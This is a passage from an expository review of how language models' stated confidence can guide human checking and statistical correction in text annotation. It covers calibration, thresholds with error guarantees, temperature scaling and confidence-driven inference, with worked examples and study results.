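These figures give an AUROC of about 0.87 for people and 0.88 for Llama, so their confidence ranked answers about equally well. Llama was somewhat less accurate and used "high" less often. Both AUROCs are far above what most labelling tests have found for models, but Llama made only about 13 errors. The task is also unusual because the annotators agreed almost perfectly and the prompt plainly showed whether the neighbouring languages supported the same answer.

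Experts' confidence can be useless as a sign of accuracy when the standard is hard to define. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 journal editors and editorial board members sorted management research ideas into four tiers. The correct tier was that of the journal that had published the work. The experts were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and were no more confident when they were right. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, although they shared a rough sense of which ideas were better. They apparently drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. An expert who applies their own boundaries consistently has no reason to report low confidence, and the same is true of a model that misapplies a category.

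People's confidence ratings also partly reflect the strength of what they are judging. In *Emotion Ratings* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2021), people separated neutral sentences from emotional ones and rated their confidence. Confidence was a fair guide to where annotators disagreed, but it also rose with the intensity of the emotion. GPT-4o's confidence about politeness has the same ambiguity. The human result suggests that better prompt wording may not remove it entirely, since people confuse confidence with intensity even without an oddly worded prompt.

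On other tasks, people seem to have an advantage. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), hasty generalizations often misled people, but people were relatively unsure about them. Models tended to be more confident about the kinds of fallacy that misled them most, which were the ones they rated as more logical. This pattern is across types of fallacy and may not hold for individual arguments. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and chatbots both overestimated how well they would do on trivia and picture-guessing games, but only people lowered their estimates afterwards.

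An annotator's confidence can also help predict a model's mistakes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), people marked 79 cases as clear and 21 as uncertain. Five models together had an error rate of about 6% on the clear cases and 35% on the uncertain ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* looked at story comparisons to which a model gave its highest confidence. The model agreed with annotators 97.0% of the time where they were also most confident, but only about two thirds of the time where they were least sure. Recording annotators' confidence along with their labels takes little extra work, and it would help show whether a model's mismatches are on texts that people found easy.

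Human labels are a fair test of a model's confidence only if annotators choose them without seeing the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers on subjective tasks. Those who saw a model's suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring models against these assisted labels raised the F1 score for some categories by as much as 0.56. A model's stated confidence would look better too, because the annotators had partly copied its answers.

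Showing people a model's confidence could make this worse. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions before and after seeing a model's answer. When they saw only the answer, their accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and their confidence from 67% to 78%. When they also saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose from about 69% to 85%.

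### Low confidence as a warning or as a report

Suppose a model labels a text "polite" with a confidence of 0.6, and the annotators turn out to be split. The low confidence could be a sign that the label may be wrong. It could also accurately reflect the text's ambiguity, in which case a higher confidence would have been misleading. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes these as two kinds of uncertainty, one about the model's own errors and one about how people would answer. If a model gives every answer the same probability, all the answers could be plausible, or the prediction could be untrustworthy.

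The reasons for treating low confidence as a warning are mostly practical. A dataset usually needs one label per text, and models' labels differ from people's more often on texts that people find difficult. Low confidence therefore helps find likely mismatches, whatever their cause. Some low-confidence texts also aren't ambiguous. If five annotators all call a request impolite and the model outputs "polite, 0.6", the model had trouble with a text that was clear to people.

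But the warning view assumes that a person can correct the label. When annotators are closely split on a text, a single reviewer adds one more vote and can't settle which label is correct. In the example with 100 sentences split three to two, the model's labels all matched the majority. A sixth annotator with similar views would change about 40 of them to the minority's choice. Agreement with the majority would fall from 100% to about 60%, yet the changes would be recorded as 40 corrected errors.

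To find out which situation it is in, a team can collect several independent votes on a sample of the low-confidence texts. If people agree with each other and not with the model, the model is making errors. If they split, the cause may be the text or the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested the instructions on one task by adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, so much of the apparent ambiguity in those texts had come from gaps in the rules. With the longer instructions, several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 against the coders, although two small models did worse.

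Some texts will stay ambiguous under any rules, so the study proposes reporting a range instead of forcing a choice. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly in a category and another 100 could go either way, the category's share is between 30% and 40%. The range shows this uncertainty, but it can be too wide to be useful when many texts are ambiguous.

Another option is to ask the model both what share of annotators would choose its label and how likely it is that most of them would. For the sentences that split people three to two, a model that understood the situation would answer 60% and 100%. For the unanimous sentences, of which it gets 60 right, it would answer 60% to both. Researchers would need to test whether models can distinguish the two questions, since a model may well give the same familiar number twice.

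## Using stated confidence to decide what people check

The argument for accepting confident labels implies that a team should keep the labels with high stated confidence and have people check the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of historical documents, calls this the dominant way of combining models and human annotators. This approach can work even when the confidence scores are unreliable, provided that people also label a random sample of the texts. How the team should use the labels from that sample depends on whether it needs accurate labels or an accurate statistic, such as the share of requests that are polite.

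### Setting a threshold on a labelled sample

A threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. In a test of qualitative coding, *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found that GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a team that accepted only labels above 0.9 without checking would have had to check all of them. Gemini Flash gave more than 91% of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or higher, but agreement hardly changed with confidence below 0.9, so a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 would have helped little. With Claude Opus, however, agreement was 54 points higher at high confidence than at low confidence.

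The accuracy of labels above a fixed confidence threshold is also hard to predict for a new task. For the classifier Jev in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, the 95% interval for the median accuracy of labels with confidence of at least 0.9 ran from 69% to 90%. Leaving out the empathy task raised the median by less than one point.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) chooses the threshold using a sample that people have labelled. A team using this method first decides what share of wrong labels it can tolerate in the finished dataset and how sure it wants to be of staying below that share. Suppose the team has 10,000 requests, tolerates 5% errors and wants to be 95% sure. People label 500 requests chosen at random, and the team compares their labels with the model's.

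| Threshold | Sampled labels accepted | Wrong labels among them | Estimated errors in the finished dataset | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 350 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.7 | 450 | 35 | 7.0% | 8.9% |

The estimated error rate L is the number of wrong accepted labels divided by all 500, because people will label the remaining texts and the method counts their labels as correct. With m sampled labels, a simple upper bound is

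upper bound = L + 1.645 × √(L(1 − L)/m)

The team has to use a threshold of 0.9, because at 0.8 the estimated error rate is below 5% but the true rate could easily be above it. If people labelled a larger sample of 2,000 requests and found the same error rates, the upper bound at 0.8 would be 4.7%, and the team could accept 70% of the model's labels instead of 40%. The total number of human labels, including the sample, would fall from about 6,200 to 4,400.

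Testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee. Lowering the threshold can only add errors, so the procedure fails only if the upper bound is too low at the first threshold where the true error rate exceeds 5%. The guarantee also holds however bad the confidence scores are, but people have to label more texts if the scores don't separate right labels from wrong ones.

But the guarantee covers the whole dataset, not the labels that the team accepts. In the example, 2% of the finished dataset is wrong at a threshold of 0.9, but 5% of the accepted labels are. The guarantee also applies only to the texts from which the team drew its sample, so next year's requests would need a new sample.

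A very small random sample gives little assurance. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a model that extracted information from clinical trial documents. Reviewers agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and on all 24 items from a random sample of the rest. The study concludes that the result is about as accurate as fully manual annotation by two independent people. But even with all 24 sampled items correct, the true error rate outside the low-confidence group could be as high as 12%. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all five errors would fall among the 40 low-confidence items about 9% of the time.

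If the reviewers saw the model's answer first, they may also have deferred to it. *Double Triangle Annotation* tries to reduce this effect by showing reviewers two conflicting answers, so that they have to choose between them instead of just approving a single answer.

### Confident errors in one group

A dataset can meet its accuracy target and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a team compares 1,000 requests from Wikipedia with 1,000 from Stack Exchange, and half the requests from each site are polite. The team accepts the model's 1,600 confident labels, of which 95% are right, and people label the other 400 correctly. The finished dataset has 80 errors, or 4%.

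If the errors are spread evenly over both sites and both labels, they cancel out. If all 80 are polite Stack Exchange requests that the model labeled impolite with high confidence, the team will estimate that 50% of requests are polite on Wikipedia and 42% on Stack Exchange. This difference is about 3.6 standard errors from zero, so it would be highly significant in an ordinary test. Checking more low-confidence labels wouldn't help, because none of the errors are among them.

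High accuracy gives limited protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues tested whether replacing human labels with a model's changes the conclusions of a statistical analysis. On one task, which used essays by eleven-year-olds, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time.

### Recalibrating stated probabilities

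Recalibration uses human labels to replace stated probabilities with more accurate ones. The most common method, temperature scaling, adjusts them all with a single number, τ. This is also called a temperature but has nothing to do with the setting that controls sampling. If p_c is the stated probability of category c, the corrected probability is

p′_c = p_c^(1/τ) / Σ_k p_k^(1/τ)

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which corrects overconfidence, and a τ below 1 does the opposite. With τ = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 for "polite" and 0.1 for "impolite" become 0.75 and 0.25. The team picks the τ that best fits the probabilities to its human labels.

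*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) points out an easy mistake in applying temperature scaling to a chatbot's stated confidence. Temperature scaling normally starts from a classifier's raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. A chatbot states probabilities directly, and applying softmax to these flattens them. A stated 100% becomes 73% with two categories and about 4% with 60. On film reviews, this mistake led to a τ of 0.31 for an overconfident model, a value that would normally indicate underconfidence. Taking the logarithm of the stated probabilities first avoids the problem and gives the formula above.

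They tested this on three models that are now old, fitting τ on about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled texts per task. The table shows expected calibration error before and after.

| Task | Categories | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 60 | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

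Calibration error fell in all nine cases. For Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, it halved, but log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, rose from 2.106 to 2.301. The labels didn't change, so the models still got only 51% to 55% of the emotions right.

With two categories, temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so people would check the same texts as before. It also can't lower a stated 100% unless the team first replaces the zeros with small positive numbers, because probabilities of 1 and 0 stay the same at any temperature τ.

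Correcting confidence separately for each group can change how labels rank by confidence. Candès and colleagues sort the sampled labels by group and stated uncertainty (one minus the confidence). For each combination, they adjust the stated uncertainty by adding the observed error rate minus the average stated uncertainty, and they repeat this until all the differences are small. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for many requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, but is wrong on 4% of the Wikipedia requests and 20% of the Stack Exchange requests. The corrected confidence is 0.96 for Wikipedia and 0.80 for Stack Exchange, so a threshold of 0.9 sends only the Stack Exchange requests to people.

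This works only for groups the team has thought of, and it needs enough labels in each group. With 200 human labels spread over two groups and five levels of confidence, each combination has about 20 labels. If the true error rate in a combination were 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the labels

Researchers who need only a statistic can leave most wrong labels uncorrected and estimate their combined effect on it. Gligorić and colleagues developed a method that does this, called confidence-driven inference. It has four parts, which are easiest to follow for a simple average, such as the share of requests that are polite.

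The first part of the method predicts how wrong the language model's label is likely to be. As people label texts, the method trains a small statistical model that uses the stated confidence to predict the squared difference between the human label and the language model's label. It retrains this predictor about every 50 or 100 new labels. If 45% of the labels with a stated confidence of 0.9 are wrong, the predictor can learn that.

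The second part uses the predicted error to set the probability π_i that a person checks text i:

π_i ∝ √(predicted squared error of label i)

The team scales the probabilities so that they sum to the number of human labels it can afford. A label with a 45% chance of being wrong is three times as likely to be checked as one with a 5% chance, because √0.45 is three times √0.05.

The third part is the correction. Let Ĥ_i be the model's label and H_i the human label, each 1 for "polite" and 0 for "impolite". Let ξ_i be 1 if a person checks the text and 0 if not. The estimated share of polite requests among n texts is

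θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [λĤ_i + (H_i − λĤ_i) × ξ_i/π_i]

This example sets the tuning weight λ, explained later, to 1. Suppose the model labels a request 1, a person would label it 0, and the chance of a check is 0.2. If a person checks it, the request contributes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4 to the sum. If nobody does, it contributes 1. On average it contributes 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0, which is the human label.

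The −4 is outside the range of the labels, which can only be 0 or 1, because it also accounts for similar errors that nobody checked. The same cancellation happens for every text, since ξ_i/π_i is 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the model's labels are, as long as the team knows each text's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. A plain threshold breaks the last condition because it never selects confident labels for checking.

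Being right on average isn't enough if the estimate varies a lot. The contribution of one text has a variance of

(H_i − λĤ_i)² × (1 − π_i)/π_i

For the request above, this is 4 if the chance of a check is 0.2 and 1 if it is 0.5. With λ = 1, a correctly labelled text has a variance of 0, so checking it is a waste. The square root in the second part comes from minimizing the sum of these variances for a fixed number of checks.

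Suppose a model's error rate is 5% on 800 requests and 45% on another 200, and its stated confidence separates the two groups. With 280 checks, the rule gives each request in the first group a 0.2 chance of being checked and each request in the second a 0.6 chance. Choosing requests at random with equal chances would take about 371 checks to reach the same precision.

The fourth part is the tuning weight λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 0 the model's labels have no effect, and at λ = 1 they are used fully. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest estimated variance. In the formula above, if every text has the same chance of a check, the best λ is the share of the model's "polite" labels that are right. With λ = 0.8, the mislabelled request contributes −3.2 or 0.8, which still averages 0 but varies less than the −4 or 1 it contributes with λ = 1.

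The tuning weight ensures that, for large samples, using the model's labels is no worse than ignoring them, but it doesn't protect against a bad choice of texts to check. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that misleading confidence scores could make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels for the same number of randomly chosen texts.

### Results with 500 human labels

Gligorić and colleagues used the method to estimate five quantities from their politeness, stance and political-leaning data. For politeness, they estimated how a request's perceived politeness is related to hedging (cautious wording) and to words such as "we" and "our". They measured precision by effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen human labels that would give an equally precise estimate without the model. They also measured coverage, the share of 90% confidence intervals that contained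 the value from the full set of human labels.

The comparison method in the table also corrects the model's labels, but people check randomly chosen texts and λ is fixed at 1. The last column is for ordinary intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, comparison method | Coverage, model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
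| "We" or "our" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Affirming words and stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels were as useful as 650, and a gain of 319% means that they were as useful as about 2,100. The confidence-driven intervals were still valid, with coverage between 91% and 97%.

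The stance result shows that uncorrected labels can reverse a finding. In the human labels, headlines with affirming words such as "expert" or "proven" were less likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern, but in GPT-4o's labels they were more likely to. This happened even though GPT-4o agreed with people better on stance than on the other two tasks. The result depends on whether errors are more common in headlines with affirming words, which Cohen's kappa doesn't measure because it treats all errors alike.

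The method doesn't need a strong model. With GPT-3.5, the gains ranged from 17% to 321%, while the comparison method did worse than human labels alone on three of the five quantities.

### How much the confidence contributes

These results show that the whole method works, but not that stated confidence is the reason. The comparison method lacks the tuning weight, so some of the difference doesn't come from the choice of texts to check. In the two politeness analyses, the confidence-driven method also favours requests that have a large influence on the result, which it can identify from their wording alone. That may explain much of the 319% gain, the largest of the five. For the share of right-leaning articles, where the method doesn't weight texts by influence, the gain was only about three points higher than the comparison method's.

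Gligorić and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding random noise to GPT-4o's confidence about stance and running the whole method with the noisy scores. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of right and wrong labels no longer differed significantly (p = 0.06). Even so, 500 human labels were worth about 704 with the noisy scores, a gain of 40.9%, compared with about 717 with the original scores, a gain of 43.5%.

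Even that small difference may not be real, since the gains at intermediate noise levels ranged from 39.6% to 42.8% in no clear order. The comparison method had a gain of −3.5% in this test, so the confidence-driven method kept almost all of its advantage despite the noise. The researchers attribute this to the tuning weight. However, the gain for stance at the same budget was 103% in their main comparison. The reason for the difference isn't clear, so the exact sizes of the gains should be treated with some caution.

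The formula predicts a weak effect for a realistic model. The earlier example, in which confidence reduced the checks needed from 371 to 280, assumed error rates of 5% and 45%, which imply an AUROC of 0.78. If the model is instead wrong on 20% of the 800 confident labels and 45% of the other 200, the AUROC is 0.61, which is closer to the values in many tests of stated confidence. With 275 checks, choosing texts by confidence then helps about as much as nine extra random checks. The gain is small because the square root narrows the differences between texts and most of the errors are among the confident labels.

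Stated confidence could help more with a model that ranks its labels better. The noise test covers only one model and one task, and nobody has repeated it with newer, better-calibrated models.

### Remedies on 37 tasks

Baumann and colleagues tested confidence-driven inference much more widely, on 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether an analysis with fewer human labels reached the same conclusion as one with all of them. They counted a significant difference as a false positive if it appeared only with fewer labels, and as a missed effect if it appeared only with all of them.

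They combined three ways of choosing texts for people to label with three ways of using the labels. People labeled a random sample, the texts on which the model stated the lowest confidence, or a sample chosen by predicted error, as in confidence-driven inference. They then analyzed only the human labels, replaced the model's labels with human ones where these existed, or applied a statistical correction.

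A team that checks low-confidence labels and then analyses the whole dataset as if it were correct is replacing only some of the model's labels. This approach gave false-positive rates between 30% and 38%, as did using the model's labels alone, although the tests were supposed to allow only 5%. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

However, the corrected analyses missed more effects, and their rate of missed or reversed effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply mixed human and model labels. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a difference that is significant with several thousand human labels may be far too small to detect with 100. The uncorrected analyses found more real effects partly because they reported more effects overall, whether real or not.

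More surprisingly, human labels alone often did better than the corrected estimates. With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, human labels alone gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Their overall risk of a wrong conclusion, counting cases with and without a real difference equally, was about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for model labels alone, depending on the model.

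In theory, the tuning weight λ should prevent confidence-driven inference from doing worse than its human labels would alone. But this guarantee applies to large samples, and many of the tests had few human labels. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with several categories into yes-or-no comparisons, some of them for rare categories, so 100 human labels might include only a handful of positive cases. The error predictor started from 25 labels. When the calculation became unstable, they set λ to 0, which discards the model's labels. These are possible explanations, but the study doesn't test them separately.

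How the researchers chose texts for people to label made little difference. Random, low-confidence and predicted-error samples gave almost the same results, whether the researchers used only the human labels or mixed them with model labels. This agrees with the noise test. The evidence is less complete for corrected estimates, because confidence-driven inference always used its own sampling method. Testing it with random sampling would have shown directly how much the confidence scores added.

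Choosing the model that best matched the human labels also reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the best choice in 49% of cases.

### Using the whole probability vector

Stated confidence can improve an estimate without affecting which texts people check. *Beyond Hard Labels* selects texts for human labelling at random within groups and uses the model's probabilities in the correction. Its direct correction is the formula above with λ = 1, except that the probability of a category can replace the model's 0 or 1.

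The advantage comes from having smaller errors to correct. Suppose a model gives "polite" a probability of 0.6 for many requests, and 60% of them are polite. If the estimate counts them all as polite, with a value of 1, the average squared error is 0.40. If it uses 0.6, the average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the model is overconfident and states 0.95 for the same requests, using 0.95 gives an average of 0.36, so most of the advantage disappears.

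The study estimated how category shares varied between groups, such as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets. Besides the news sentences and hate speech comments, it used 4,271 reports of protest events in four categories, including rallies and marches. The human labels were 500 judgments on 100 news sentences, one set of labels for 300 comments, and 450 event labels. The researchers repeated the random choice of texts 2,000 times. They also tested a learned correction, which first trains a small model to predict the human labels from the language model's output and the groups being compared.

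The table shows the typical error of the estimates for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

| Method | News sentences | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, labels | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| No correction, probabilities | 16.80 | 3.84 | 4.06 |
| Direct correction, labels | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Direct correction, probabilities | 9.82 | 5.62 | 4.53 |
| Learned correction, labels | 11.51 | 4.81 | 4.40 |
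| Learned correction, probabilities | 11.30 | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Human labels only | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |

Across all three models and datasets, using the models' probabilities instead of their labels reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with learned correction. Without human labels, the probabilities were better in only five of nine cases. A model's probabilities can be informative but still too high for one category or group of texts, and detecting this requires human labels.

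Direct correction can give worse estimates than human labels alone, as it did for Qwen on hate speech, even with probabilities. The tuning weight is meant to solve this problem. The learned correction with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine cases.

On the protest events, the uncorrected estimates had the lowest errors, also for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. This is probably because the models' errors caused little bias there, while a correction based on 450 labels adds some random variation. A team can't know this in advance without human labels. Labeling more texts also reduces the corrected error but not the uncorrected one.

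The researchers also checked that the benefit came from the model's uncertainty and not just from using decimals. In a simulation, they gave every text a probability of 0.70 for the chosen category and 0.15 for each of the other two. The learned correction then gave exactly the same results with probabilities as with labels.

With the learned correction, human work fell modestly, and the only extra step was asking for the probabilities. Reaching the same precision took 5.7% to 11.9% fewer human judgments on the news sentences and 6.8% to 11.1% fewer on the protest events. On hate speech, with 150 labelled comments, the reduction was 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3-32B and about zero for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was overconfident.
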